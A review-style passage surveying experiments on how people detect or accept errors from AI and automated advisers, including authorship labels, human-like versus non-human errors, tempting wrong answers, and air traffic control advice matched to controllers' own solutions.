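A rating of 2 meant "slightly" accurate, 3 "somewhat" and 4 "mostly", so either label that put a human first raised the average rating of the fallacies from below "somewhat" to above it. The pattern was the same among the 415 participants who correctly recalled which label they had seen. Three AI models rated the same comments under the same labels, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between labels.

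Participants rated comments instead of flagging errors, so the study has no hit rate. Human labels raised the ratings of fallacious comments but not those of sound comments, which had room to rise at about 3.8 out of 5. If the labels had simply made people more generous, both should have risen. The labels therefore made people worse at separating bad arguments from good ones, which resembles a loss of sensitivity more than a change of threshold. However, people may rarely give a short news comment more than 4, which would hide a general increase in generosity.

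The difference came from readers favouring human authors rather than penalising AI, since fallacies with an AI label did no worse than those with no label. This is a little surprising, because one might expect readers to assume a person had written an unlabelled comment.

The two mixed labels had very different effects. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas that a person had refined. They seem to have responded to whose ideas they thought they were reading rather than to whether AI was involved.

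Less careful reading may explain part of the effect. Participants who saw either of the labels that put a human first spent about 25 minutes on the comments, while the others spent about 28, a difference of roughly six seconds per comment. This fits Mercier and Sperber's prediction that a speaker's standing affects how hard people try to understand an argument, though it doesn't show that the shorter reading time caused the higher ratings. Participants were about equally confident under every label, so those who missed more showed no sign of knowing it.

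Raters who train or evaluate a model usually know that an AI wrote the output, so they are closer to the group that saw the AI label and separated fallacies from sound arguments fairly well. Other readers may not know, such as the colleagues of an employee who edits a model's draft and sends it under her own name. The experiment suggests that these readers would be more likely to accept the draft's fallacies. Nahar and colleagues kept the wording the same, so their results don't show whether human-sounding prose has a similar effect on readers who know that an AI wrote it.

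## Experiments with advisers that make human-like or non-human mistakes

Researchers have compared human-like errors with non-human ones by building simulated advisers, which are programs that suggest an answer for a person to accept or reject. The advisers are equally accurate but fail on different questions. Most of these experiments measured reliance or trust, but one also recorded which wrong answers people approved.

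### Equally accurate advisers with different errors

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, used three prediction tasks. Participants judged whether someone in a photograph was over 21, predicted from a summary of a speed date whether one dater wanted to meet the other again, or predicted from a defendant's profile whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Each task had 50 cases with known outcomes.

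Of the 901 participants, 305 answered without advice, which showed the researchers which cases people find hard. The researchers then created the advisers by changing some of the right answers to wrong ones. One adviser made human-like errors, on the cases that the fewest people had got right. Another made non-human errors, on the cases that the most people had got right, and a third made errors at random. Within each task, all three were equally accurate. In one version they were as accurate as the first group's majority vote (60%, 64% or 76%, depending on the task), and in another they were right 84% of the time.

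Each of the other 596 participants worked with one adviser. For every case, they gave an answer, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the adviser had been right, so they could see where the adviser tended to fail. During the last 25, they got no feedback, but they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

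| Adviser's errors | How often it opposed the participant | Opposing advice taken | Taken when right | Taken when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% |
| Non-human | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% |

The last two columns come from adding up the coefficients in the paper's statistical model. Each question had two possible answers, so when wrong advice contradicted a participant's answer, that answer was right. In those cases, participants switched to the wrong answer 34% of the time with the human-like adviser and 12% of the time with the non-human one. The non-human adviser still had more influence overall, because its advice differed from participants' answers more than twice as often. It raised their agreement with its advice by about 14 percentage points, compared with 10 for the human-like adviser.

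These rates leave out the adviser's errors that participants had already made themselves, which also count as misses. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the total, assuming that participants were spread evenly over the tasks and accuracy levels. Participants' first answers matched about 72% of the human-like adviser's errors and 9% of the non-human adviser's. Including those who then switched to the adviser's answer, participants accepted about 82% of the human-like errors, 48% of the random ones and 20% of the non-human ones. The gap between human-like and non-human errors was just as wide before participants saw the advice, so it comes mainly from people and the adviser failing on the same cases, as the catch-rate formula would predict.

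Participants thought the human-like adviser was more useful, more predictable and about 6 percentage points more accurate than the non-human one, although the two were equally accurate. But these ratings don't readily explain how much participants relied on each adviser. They rated the non-human adviser significantly lower than the random one for usefulness and accuracy, and the human-like adviser no higher than the random one. Yet they took significantly more opposing advice from the human-like adviser than from the random one, while they took less from the non-human adviser than from the random one, but not significantly less.

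Final accuracy was slightly higher with the non-human adviser, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. On the same rough reconstruction, people started at about 63% and finished at 73% with the non-human adviser and 70% with the human-like one. Someone who took all the right advice and none of the wrong advice would have scored about 98% with the non-human adviser and 82% with the human-like one. An adviser that makes mistakes on questions people get right can correct more of their errors, but these participants ignored most of its corrections.

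### Hard questions and shared errors

The human-like adviser's wrong advice concerned harder cases, which may be why people accepted more of it, rather than because the adviser resembled them. Suppose a participant correctly says that a bearded 19-year-old is under 21, and the human-like adviser disagrees. Most people get this case wrong, and she may have been guessing, so she has little reason to insist. If the non-human adviser tells her that a ten-year-old is over 21, she will probably ignore it, but she would ignore the same advice from anyone.

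Grgić-Hlača and colleagues didn't ask participants how sure they were. Their statistical model includes a term for each question, which could have adjusted for difficulty, but its estimates match the raw percentages almost exactly, so it seems to have removed little of the difference. The random adviser could help separate the two explanations because it erred on both hard and easy cases. If people accepted its errors on hard cases about as often as the human-like adviser's, difficulty would explain most of the gap. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

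An experiment in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of difficulty more clearly. It used sentences that people had written to describe either a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy, so the right label was known even when the sentence was vague. A first group of 54 people classified the sentences. Everyone got the easy ones right, such as a request for lots of pockets and a hood. About 70–80% were right on the difficult ones, and about 40–60% on those the researchers called impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

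The researchers then invented three classifiers. Each labelled the same 30 sentences, ten of each kind, and got eight wrong, but one made all its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on impossible ones. Each classifier had 45 participants, who marked every label as correct or incorrect. This is a measure of detection, and the published agreement rates imply these results:

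| Sentences | Wrong labels approved | Right labels approved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 99–100% |
| Difficult | 50% | 90–91% |
| Impossible | 64% | 78–80% |

Participants caught almost every mistake on easy sentences. On harder sentences, they approved more of the wrong labels and were also worse at telling wrong labels from right ones. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures this ability, was about 1.3 on difficult sentences and 0.4 on impossible ones.

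Participants approved 50% of the wrong labels on difficult sentences, but they should have approved about 20–30% if they had classified each sentence themselves and compared their answer with the label. Some explained that they had agreed with the label whenever they were in doubt. Difficulty therefore leads people to miss errors either because they make the same mistake themselves or because they are unsure and accept the suggestion.

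The classifier's record seems to have mattered much less. People who had seen eight blunders on easy sentences still approved 91% of the right labels on difficult sentences and 80% of those on impossible ones, compared with 90% and 78% for people whose classifiers had made no blunders on easy sentences. However, Papenmeier and colleagues gave no feedback and didn't tell participants who or what had produced the labels. Grgić-Hlača's participants knew that a machine was advising them and saw its errors confirmed, so its record may have influenced them more.

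All three classifiers were right 73% of the time, but participants' average estimates were 66% for the one that failed on easy sentences, 73% for the one that failed on difficult sentences and 78% for the one that failed on impossible sentences. These differences largely reflect how many mistakes participants noticed, rather than leniency towards understandable mistakes. Participants had approved 64%, 79% and 86% of the labels respectively.

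The impossible sentences are also a poor model of human-like reasoning errors. Nobody could work out what the cheap new item was, however careful they were, whereas a rater who falls for a statistical fallacy has all the information she needs to spot it.

### Mistakes that people notice

People could also be more forgiving of a human-like mistake after they have spotted it. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, tested this with images of people near railway tracks. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants saw each image next to a copy in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. They rated the AI's performance over a sequence of ten images on a scale from 0 to 100, then explained their rating in writing.

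The AI highlighted everybody in a third of the sequences, and its average rating for these was 95. In another third it missed somebody who was relatively hard to see, for instance because an object partly hid them, and its average rating was 66. In the rest it missed somebody in plain sight, and its average rating was 54. An understandable miss therefore lowered the rating by about 29 points, and an obvious one lowered it by about 12 more.

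The participants probably noticed most misses of both kinds. Two-thirds of the sequences contained a miss, and participants mentioned one in 63% of their explanations. So the difference in ratings seems mainly to reflect how seriously they took each mistake.

However, the plausibility of the mistake may not account for all 12 points. The easy-to-see people whom the AI missed also tended to be nearer to the train, and participants rated the AI much lower for missing people in danger. When the missed person was close to the train and on the tracks, the average rating was 36 if the person was hard to see and 45 if they were easy to see, the reverse of the overall pattern. When the person was close but off the tracks, the ratings were 69 and 64, respectively. The person's position had the largest effect in the experiment, although the instructions had explained that the AI couldn't judge danger.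 Among the hard-to-see people, ratings ranged from 36 for those on the tracks just ahead to 82 for those far away and off the tracks.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, ran a field experiment in which the mistakes were more nearly equal in harm. They used real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. For instance, a chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

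The researchers paired such failures. In each pair, users had asked the same question in different words, and parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but one as much more reasonable. About 900 current or expectant parents then saw either the reasonable failures or the unreasonable ones. Both kinds of failure lowered their opinion of the chatbot, but belief in its performance fell 80% further, and trust 75% further, after unreasonable failures. At the end, 49% of those who had seen reasonable failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the others. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second, or about 15 and 6 people, went on to use it.

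This experiment is the best evidence that people judge human-like mistakes more leniently, because both groups saw failures on the same questions and the answers were equally unhelpful. It concerns trust rather than detection, since an answer about the wrong subject is easy to recognise as a failure.

### What people infer from a mistake

The parents' reaction would make sense if Dewey were a person. A human adviser who recommends baby food to someone asking about car seats probably isn't listening, and will be unreliable on other questions too. Dreyfuss and Raux call it human projection when people assume that whatever predicts human performance also predicts an AI's.

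Their theory starts from how one would judge a student. Suppose that strong students fail an easy question 5% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, while weak students fail them 40% and 90% of the time. If half of all students are strong, a student who fails the easy question has an 11% chance of being strong, and one who fails the hard question has a 36% chance, so failing the easy question is much stronger evidence that a student is weak. If an AI's errors were unrelated to how hard humans find a question, the two failures would be equally strong evidence that the AI is weak.

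ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, was close to that second case. It solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. The researchers asked 911 participants to predict its performance and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT. Participants lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail a problem that was easy for people than one that was hard, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

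*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a finding on economic choices that fits this account. People predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were substantially closer to human choices than to the model's.

Projection can lead people to trust an AI too much as well as too little. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants delegated 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants learned after each problem whether their choice had succeeded, and at the end they assigned ten more problems of each type. The best plan was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 if the AI handled them all.

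Half of the participants saw an AI with a name, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw a neutral "black box". Participants who saw the human-like AI were more likely to give everything to the AI (34% vs. 15%) and less likely to choose the best plan (55% vs. 73%). The human-like presentation seems to have encouraged the belief that anything good at hard problems must also be good at easy ones.

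A rater with that belief might stop checking the easy parts of a model's work, and so be more likely to miss non-human errors there. The experiment doesn't test this, because participants chose whom to rely on and never inspected an answer. But it shows how the same habit of thought could make people judge odd mistakes harshly when they see them, yet fail to check for others.

People don't always penalize an AI more for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram, so a bid of 25 cents made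 sense for anyone who expected the tool to succeed at least half the time.

Average bids fell as the number of failures rose, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, but this difference was not significant. In a survey, people expected AI to be less useful after failures on easy diagrams than after failures on hard ones, though the difference was small and significant only in a one-sided test.

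Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with an unusual pattern of failures if they can see the pattern clearly. Their design made the pattern easy to see by showing the diagrams roughly in order of complexity. Participants also saw a summary of the error rate before bidding, so they had less need to infer it from the kinds of failure. The diagrams varied little in difficulty, from three connected boxes to seven with a fork, and failing to link three boxes is probably less alarming than recommending baby food to somebody who needs a car seat.

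### Wrong answers that tempt people

Unlike the experiments above, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gave people an AI's tempting wrong answers to reasoning problems. The problems were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. A question of this type might ask how much a pen costs if a notebook and the pen cost £2.20 together and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people answer 20p, but the correct answer is 10p.

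In the first study, 121 people answered seven such questions alone. Another 238 could consult an AI assistant, GPT-4o with hidden instructions, but didn't have to use its answers. On each question, the assistant randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The wrong answers were therefore human-like errors in the strict sense.

Participants consulted the assistant on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Overall, they got 71% of questions right when the assistant was right and 32% when it was wrong, compared with 46% for people working alone. Having the assistant also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

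The study measured overreliance, but people who noticed an error would be unlikely to submit it as their own answer, so the 80% figure is a reasonable guide to how many errors people missed. It would be too high for people in general if weaker reasoners were more likely to consult the assistant, but the published averages suggest little bias of this kind. Participants got 71% right overall when the assistant was right, so they must have got about 45% right on the questions where they didn't consult it. People working alone got almost the same score, 46%, which implies that those who consulted the assistant would also have got about 46% right unaided. At most 54% of them would then have given the tempting wrong answer by themselves, but 80% accepted it from the assistant, so people approved more errors than they would have made, as they did with the labelled sentences.

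This experiment closely tests whether people miss human-like errors, and they missed most of them. It doesn't show that they missed them because the errors were human-like, since the assistant never gave an odd wrong answer, such as 35p for the pen. The results for right answers give some reason to doubt that explanation. The right answer to these questions conflicts with intuition, and only about half of the people who consulted the assistant would have found it unaided, but 93% accepted it. Evidently, people aren't always suspicious of an answer that differs from their own first thought. However, a right answer can pass a check and 35p would not, so the acceptance of right answers can't establish how people would have treated an odd wrong one.

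Further studies tested whether time limits, payment and feedback affected how often people adopted the assistant's wrong answers. A limit of 30 seconds per question made little difference. People who consulted the assistant adopted its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. In the last study, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw and adopted the other 58%, while participants without payment or feedback rejected 20%. People were therefore able to catch many of the errors, although the effects of payment and feedback can't be separated because the same participants received both.

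## Air traffic control simulations with advice in the controller's own style

Correct advice can still differ from how the person receiving it would solve the problem. Air traffic control is a useful setting for studying this because most traffic problems have several safe solutions. Researchers can therefore give a controller safe advice that follows either her own strategy or a colleague's. The experiments in this section measured whether controllers accepted such advice. Only one of them, an older laboratory study, included errors to detect.

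### Why competent controllers choose different solutions

En-route controllers manage aircraft between airports and must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft are on course to breach both limits, the controller has to notice this conflict and change the heading, speed or altitude of one or both.

Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), gives the example of two aircraft at the same height and speed whose paths cross at right angles. If nobody acts, they will reach the crossing point together. To keep them 5 miles apart, one must still be about 7.1 miles (5 × √2) short of the crossing point when the other passes through it.

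Either aircraft could go first. Many controllers turn one behind the other so they don't need to watch the pair closely. Others turn both slightly, so the aircraft share the detour. Under international right-of-way rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right gives way, and a program designed to save fuel might choose another solution. All of these solutions can be safe, and the best one depends on how one weighs fuel and delay against the controller's workload.

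Such differences can make automated advice hard to use. CORA, a European decision aid, offered controllers about four solutions to each conflict, based on controllers' own rules of thumb. In small trials, controllers spent a lot of time searching for a solution they liked, and sometimes doubted that a suggestion would work. Preferences also varied between control centres. Controllers in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö tended to change their altitude.

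Strategic conformance covers both the solution and the reasoning behind it, and either can match without the other. Suppose a system advises turning aircraft A behind aircraft B. The solution matches the controller's if she would have done the same, and the reasoning matches if the system chose to turn A for the same reason she would have, perhaps because A is slower. She can't see how the system reached its advice, so Westin's definition refers to its apparent reasoning. If the solution matches hers, she will probably assume that the reasoning does too, even if it doesn't. Strategic conformance is narrower than the similarity of values and choices that researchers have studied in other tasks.

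### Controllers who received their own solutions

The first experiment was part of MUFASA, a project within SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) gives an early report of the results, and Westin's thesis describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 16 controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland, including three trainees near the end of their training.

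The controllers first solved conflicts without advice. Each scenario lasted two minutes, ran at four times normal speed and contained one conflict designed by the researchers. All aircraft stayed at the same altitude, so controllers could change only heading and speed. A display used red or yellow to mark headings that would lead to a conflict. Controllers met each conflict four times, but the researchers rotated the map and renamed the waypoints to make the repeats hard to recognise.

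Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice. The same controllers then came back and worked through the scenarios with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half came from a colleague who had solved it differently, for instance by turning the other aircraft. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice, and if they rejected it they could solve the conflict themselves. None reported recognising their own solutions.

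| Response | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement (standard deviations from the average) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Average time to accept | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Average time to reject | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and average response time were all statistically significant. Controllers responded faster to their own solutions whether they accepted or rejected them, so more frequent acceptance doesn't fully explain the shorter average. They may have checked these solutions less, or already thought of the same solution and needed only to recognise it. Response times can't distinguish between these explanations.

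The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as the source of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. They also seemed to distinguish less between their own solutions and a colleague's when they were busy. The gap in agreement was 0.33 standard deviations in busy scenarios and 0.61 in quiet ones, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

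One interpretation is that controllers under time pressure didn't fully evaluate the advice. Several said afterwards that they felt driven by the display and cut short their own assessment when the workload was high. But elsewhere in the thesis, Westin argues that the controllers evaluated the advice adequately and had more time in quiet scenarios to try alternatives.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

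Controllers rejected their own earlier solution in a quarter of cases (64 of 256). They may have been inconsistent in how they solved the same conflict, distrusted automation, or failed to see from the display why the advice made sense. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* with 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine trainees.

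To test consistency, the researchers had each controller solve the same right-angle conflict four times, with the conflict again disguised. They then looked for patterns in the solutions, such as which aircraft the controller turned or which one passed in front. Ten of the 14 controllers followed at least one pattern in all four attempts, and all 14 did so in at least three.

The second of these results is weak evidence of settled habits. If a controller tossed a coin to decide whether an aircraft should go in front or behind, there would be a 62.5% chance that at least three of her four choices matched. By that measure, 11 of the 14 controllers were consistent, but coin tosses would produce about nine. The fact that ten controllers followed a pattern in all four attempts is better evidence, although a chance match is more likely when there are several possible patterns.

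Westin combined these data with the Shannon recordings in his thesis and found that controllers were consistent mainly in broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass ahead of or behind the other. They varied in details such as the direction and size of a turn. A controller could therefore reject a replay of her own solution because she now preferred a gentler turn.

But inconsistency would have to be very common to explain all the rejections. Controllers rejected about 43% of their colleagues' solutions and a quarter of their own. If they rejected their own abandoned solutions at the same rate as their colleagues' and accepted every solution they still favoured, they would have had to change their minds in about 58% of cases (0.25 / 0.434). The figure would be lower if they were especially likely to reject solutions they remembered working badly, which Westin considers possible.

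Controllers' descriptions of their strategies also did not reliably match what they did. Seven of the 14 consistently arranged for aircraft A to pass behind aircraft B. When asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve this conflict, nobody chose that arrangement, and four chose the reverse. Matching advice to a person's strategy therefore requires observing them at work as well as asking them.

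In the test of distrust, the researchers told the five experienced controllers before one set of scenarios that a controller had produced the advice, and before another set that automation had. A label on the screen repeated this. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so the test could hardly have shown an effect of either the label or the style. The one piece they rejected was in the controller's own style and labelled as automated.

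On questionnaires, participants rated the advice labeled as human slightly safer and more efficient, and closer to what they would have done themselves, although the solutions were the same under both labels. Two of the five also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One participant explained that there had been no reason to distrust it.

The study with nine trainees tested whether a more informative display would help. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports that they accepted advice in their own style more often than other advice, but the difference was not significant. According to the earlier paper, trainees accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 in a colleague's (66.7%), a difference of two decisions. This sample is too small to distinguish between no effect and one as large as in the Shannon experiment.

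The personal advice may also have matched each trainee's style less closely than the advice at Shannon matched each controller's. The researchers based it on each trainee's typical solution instead of an exact replay, and the trainees were just starting on-the-job training and may not have developed firm habits. The trainees said the more informative display made the reasons for a solution easier to understand, but they accepted the same amount of advice with either display.

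### Personalised advice from machine learning

MAHALO, a later SESAR project, used machine learning to generate the advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports the project's main experiment, in which 34 controllers took part in Italy and Sweden and the results for 32 were analysed. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts alone (six scenarios, each repeated six times). Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a change of heading for each conflict.

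The simulations used three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the individual controller's earlier solutions, and group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimised advice came from a model designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of controllers' preferences.

The researchers also varied how much the system explained. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest also included text giving the distance the solution would keep between the aircraft. Every controller saw each combination of advice and explanation in two conflicts, one with paths crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

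Controllers could accept the advice as given, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice altogether. Their ratings of agreement didn't consistently favour personal advice:

| Country and conflict | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Higher for optimised than for personal or group |
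| Italy, 134° | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Higher for personal and optimised than for group |
| Sweden, 134° | Higher for personal and group than for optimised |

Controllers' changes to the advice were just as mixed. In the 68-degree conflict, Italian controllers altered the planned distance between the aircraft by an average of 1.62 miles after personal advice and 0.54 miles after optimised advice. For Swedish controllers, the figures were 0.70 and 2.02 miles.

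This reversal probably arose partly because the optimised advice differed between the countries. In Italy, the optimised solution to the 68-degree conflict would have kept the aircraft 6.6 miles apart with a small turn and appeared about 20 seconds into the scenario. In Sweden, it would have kept them 10.7 miles apart, a wider margin than most controllers' own solutions left, and appeared more than a minute later.

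The personal advice was also flawed, because the researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller. They instead constructed the personal solutions from patterns in six attempts at each conflict. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers who saw only the proposed heading rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was, so in that case the experiment didn't really compare advice in a controller's own style with advice in another style.

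The researchers also divided controllers by how closely the distance they usually kept between aircraft matched the optimised advice. Those with the closer match generally responded more favourably. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the fullest explanation, for example, their median change to the planned distance was zero, compared with 2.57 miles for the other group. However, the groups contained only seven or nine people, and the researchers made many comparisons, one of which significantly favoured the group with the weaker match.

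Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an AI adviser more acceptable. The Swedish results and the Shannon experiment support this, but the Italian results don't. The evidence is stronger for the narrower conclusion that controllers prefer advice that leaves about as much space between aircraft as they usually do.

Explanations had no significant overall effect, though the data suggested that fuller ones might make controllers respond less favourably. When an explanation states a distance, a controller can more easily see that the solution differs from the one she would choose. Lower acceptance is desirable when an explanation reveals a real fault, but here the explanations mostly revealed differences in preference.

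Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the MAHALO results into design guidelines. They suggest that personalised systems may need less transparency, because an explanation matters most when the person and the system disagree. In their diagram of possible systems, they describe one that matches the controller as "doing the right thing" and one that doesn't as doing "a strange thing". This description did little harm in MAHALO, where the matching advice was also workable. But the guideline is risky when the controller and the system share a mistake, because neither will appear to be doing anything strange and the controller will get less of the information that could reveal the mistake.

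The guidelines include some protection against this. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend testing personalised systems against independent measures of performance and warn against systems that only imitate the controller. When a system has a better solution than the one a controller would prefer, they want it to explain why.

### What would happen if the advice were unsafe

The researchers made sure that every solution suggested in these simulations was workable, so controllers never missed an error by accepting advice. Most rejections meant that the controller preferred another solution. Rejections therefore count at most as false alarms, and the experiments provide no hit rate.

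The Shannon figures can still illustrate how style might affect error detection. Suppose that controllers reject advice only when they suspect a fault. Their false alarm rates would then be 25% for their own solutions and 43% for a colleague's. Suppose also that they can tell safe from unsafe solutions equally well in both styles, with a d′ of 1, but are more lenient towards their own. They would then catch about 63% of unsafe solutions in their own style and 80% of those in a colleague's.

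Controllers may accept their own solutions more often because they can see more quickly that these are safe, rather than because they are more lenient. If so, they might catch just as many unsafe solutions in their own style as in a colleague's. The display could also help them catch errors, because a dangerous heading would fall in a red or yellow zone whatever strategy had produced it, while a flaw in a written argument isn't marked.

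Westin's thesis acknowledges that the studies never varied the reliability of the advice, and warns that a familiar style could raise trust in a system that performs badly. Westin, Borst and Hilburn accept that a system built to match people will sometimes reproduce their errors. They still propose introducing new systems with advice in the controller's own style, then gradually moving towards better solutions once controllers trust the system. Controllers might then accept sound advice they would otherwise reject, but they would also have learned to trust the system before it gave them any unfamiliar advice.

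The study that inspired the replay method, *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection* (Fuld, Liu and Wickens, 1987), did measure error detection. Nine people performed a visual decision task in a manual mode and an automatic one. According to Westin, the supposed automation was a disguised replay of each person's own earlier performance. The errors were the same in both modes, but in the automatic mode people were better at telling errors from correct performance and less reluctant to report an error.

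This suggests that people can catch their own mistakes when they believe a machine made them, much as participants in the study by Trouche and colleagues often rejected their own invalid arguments when these seemed to come from someone else. However, participants reported a higher workload in the manual mode, which may have left them less attention for spotting errors. Because the comparison was between doing a task and watching it, with the same errors each time, it also can't show whether people find errors in their own style harder to catch than errors in someone else's.

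## Do people prefer an adviser that chooses or reasons as they do?

Air traffic controllers accepted their own disguised solutions more often than a colleague's, but experiments in other settings have had mixed results on whether people favour advisers that resemble them. Five of these experiments varied how closely an adviser matched a person's values, choices or habits. They measured which adviser people chose, how much people trusted it or how often people followed it, but not whether people noticed its errors.

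An adviser can agree with a person's decision without sharing her reasons. Suppose a mother wants to turn down a promotion to spend time with her children. One adviser might agree because the children need her at home, and another because refusing now leaves her free for a better offer. A third might share her concern for the children but tell her to take the job, because the extra money will help her care for them.

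### Matching decisions and matching reasons

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared these three kinds of adviser. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other, along with replies from three chatbots. In one dilemma, a best friend's 30th birthday party clashes with preparation for an important presentation. If a participant ranked loyalty above success, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision that participant's values favoured. After each dilemma, participants chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

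| What the adviser shares | Its advice to someone who ranks loyalty first | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because your friend needs you there | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because it shows you can perform under pressure | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home, because you would be too drained to be good company | 40% |

The reasons-only adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative grounded in what they care about. A general liking for matching reasons can't explain the result, because the two advisers that made the same recommendation for different reasons did about equally well. However, participants may not have noticed much difference between those two, since other people who compared such pairs of replies beforehand rated the difference in reasons at only 3.02 out of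 5 on average.

A simpler explanation is that participants cared only about the recommendation. Two of the three advisers always made the same one, which was the one the participant's questionnaire pointed to, so they split the people who preferred it. If participants preferred that recommendation 60% of the time and chose at random between the two advisers, the shares would be 30%, 30% and 40%, almost exactly as observed. If this explanation is right, people chose an adviser that agreed with them, but the questionnaire often failed to predict what they wanted to do.

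The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers didn't ask participants what they would do themselves. The preference for the reasons-only adviser was stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success. Most participants (88%) ranked concern for others higher, so in these dilemmas the reasons-only adviser usually recommended the more self-interested option. One such option was to charge a friend for playing the piano at her fundraiser, where she was already paying the other performers. Someone can value friendship highly and still want to charge. A fourth adviser that recommended the same option for the sake of success would have shown whether the reasons mattered.

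The preference also weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or selecting job candidates. They no longer saw what each adviser would say, and they could decline to use one. Among those who chose an adviser, the balance between the reasons-only adviser and the fully matched one shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the fully matched one, and no adviser was reliably ahead. If participants had earlier been choosing recommendations rather than advisers, the reasons-only adviser would probably lose its lead once the recommendations were hidden.

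The amount of control given to the adviser made a bigger difference. Participants refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message for them to edit, and 38% about who should act on their behalf. The questions about consulting and acting concerned the same six tasks, so the gap between 12% and 38% reflects the adviser's role. The drafting questions used different situations, so their result is less comparable.

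### Advisers that adapt to the user

In *The Impact of Behavioral Similarity on DSS Advice Acceptance*, Campbell, Keil and Boodraj (2022) ran a field experiment with a decision aid designed to behave like its user. The decisions were semi-structured, meaning partly routine and partly a matter of judgement. Users accepted more advice from the aid that behaved like them.

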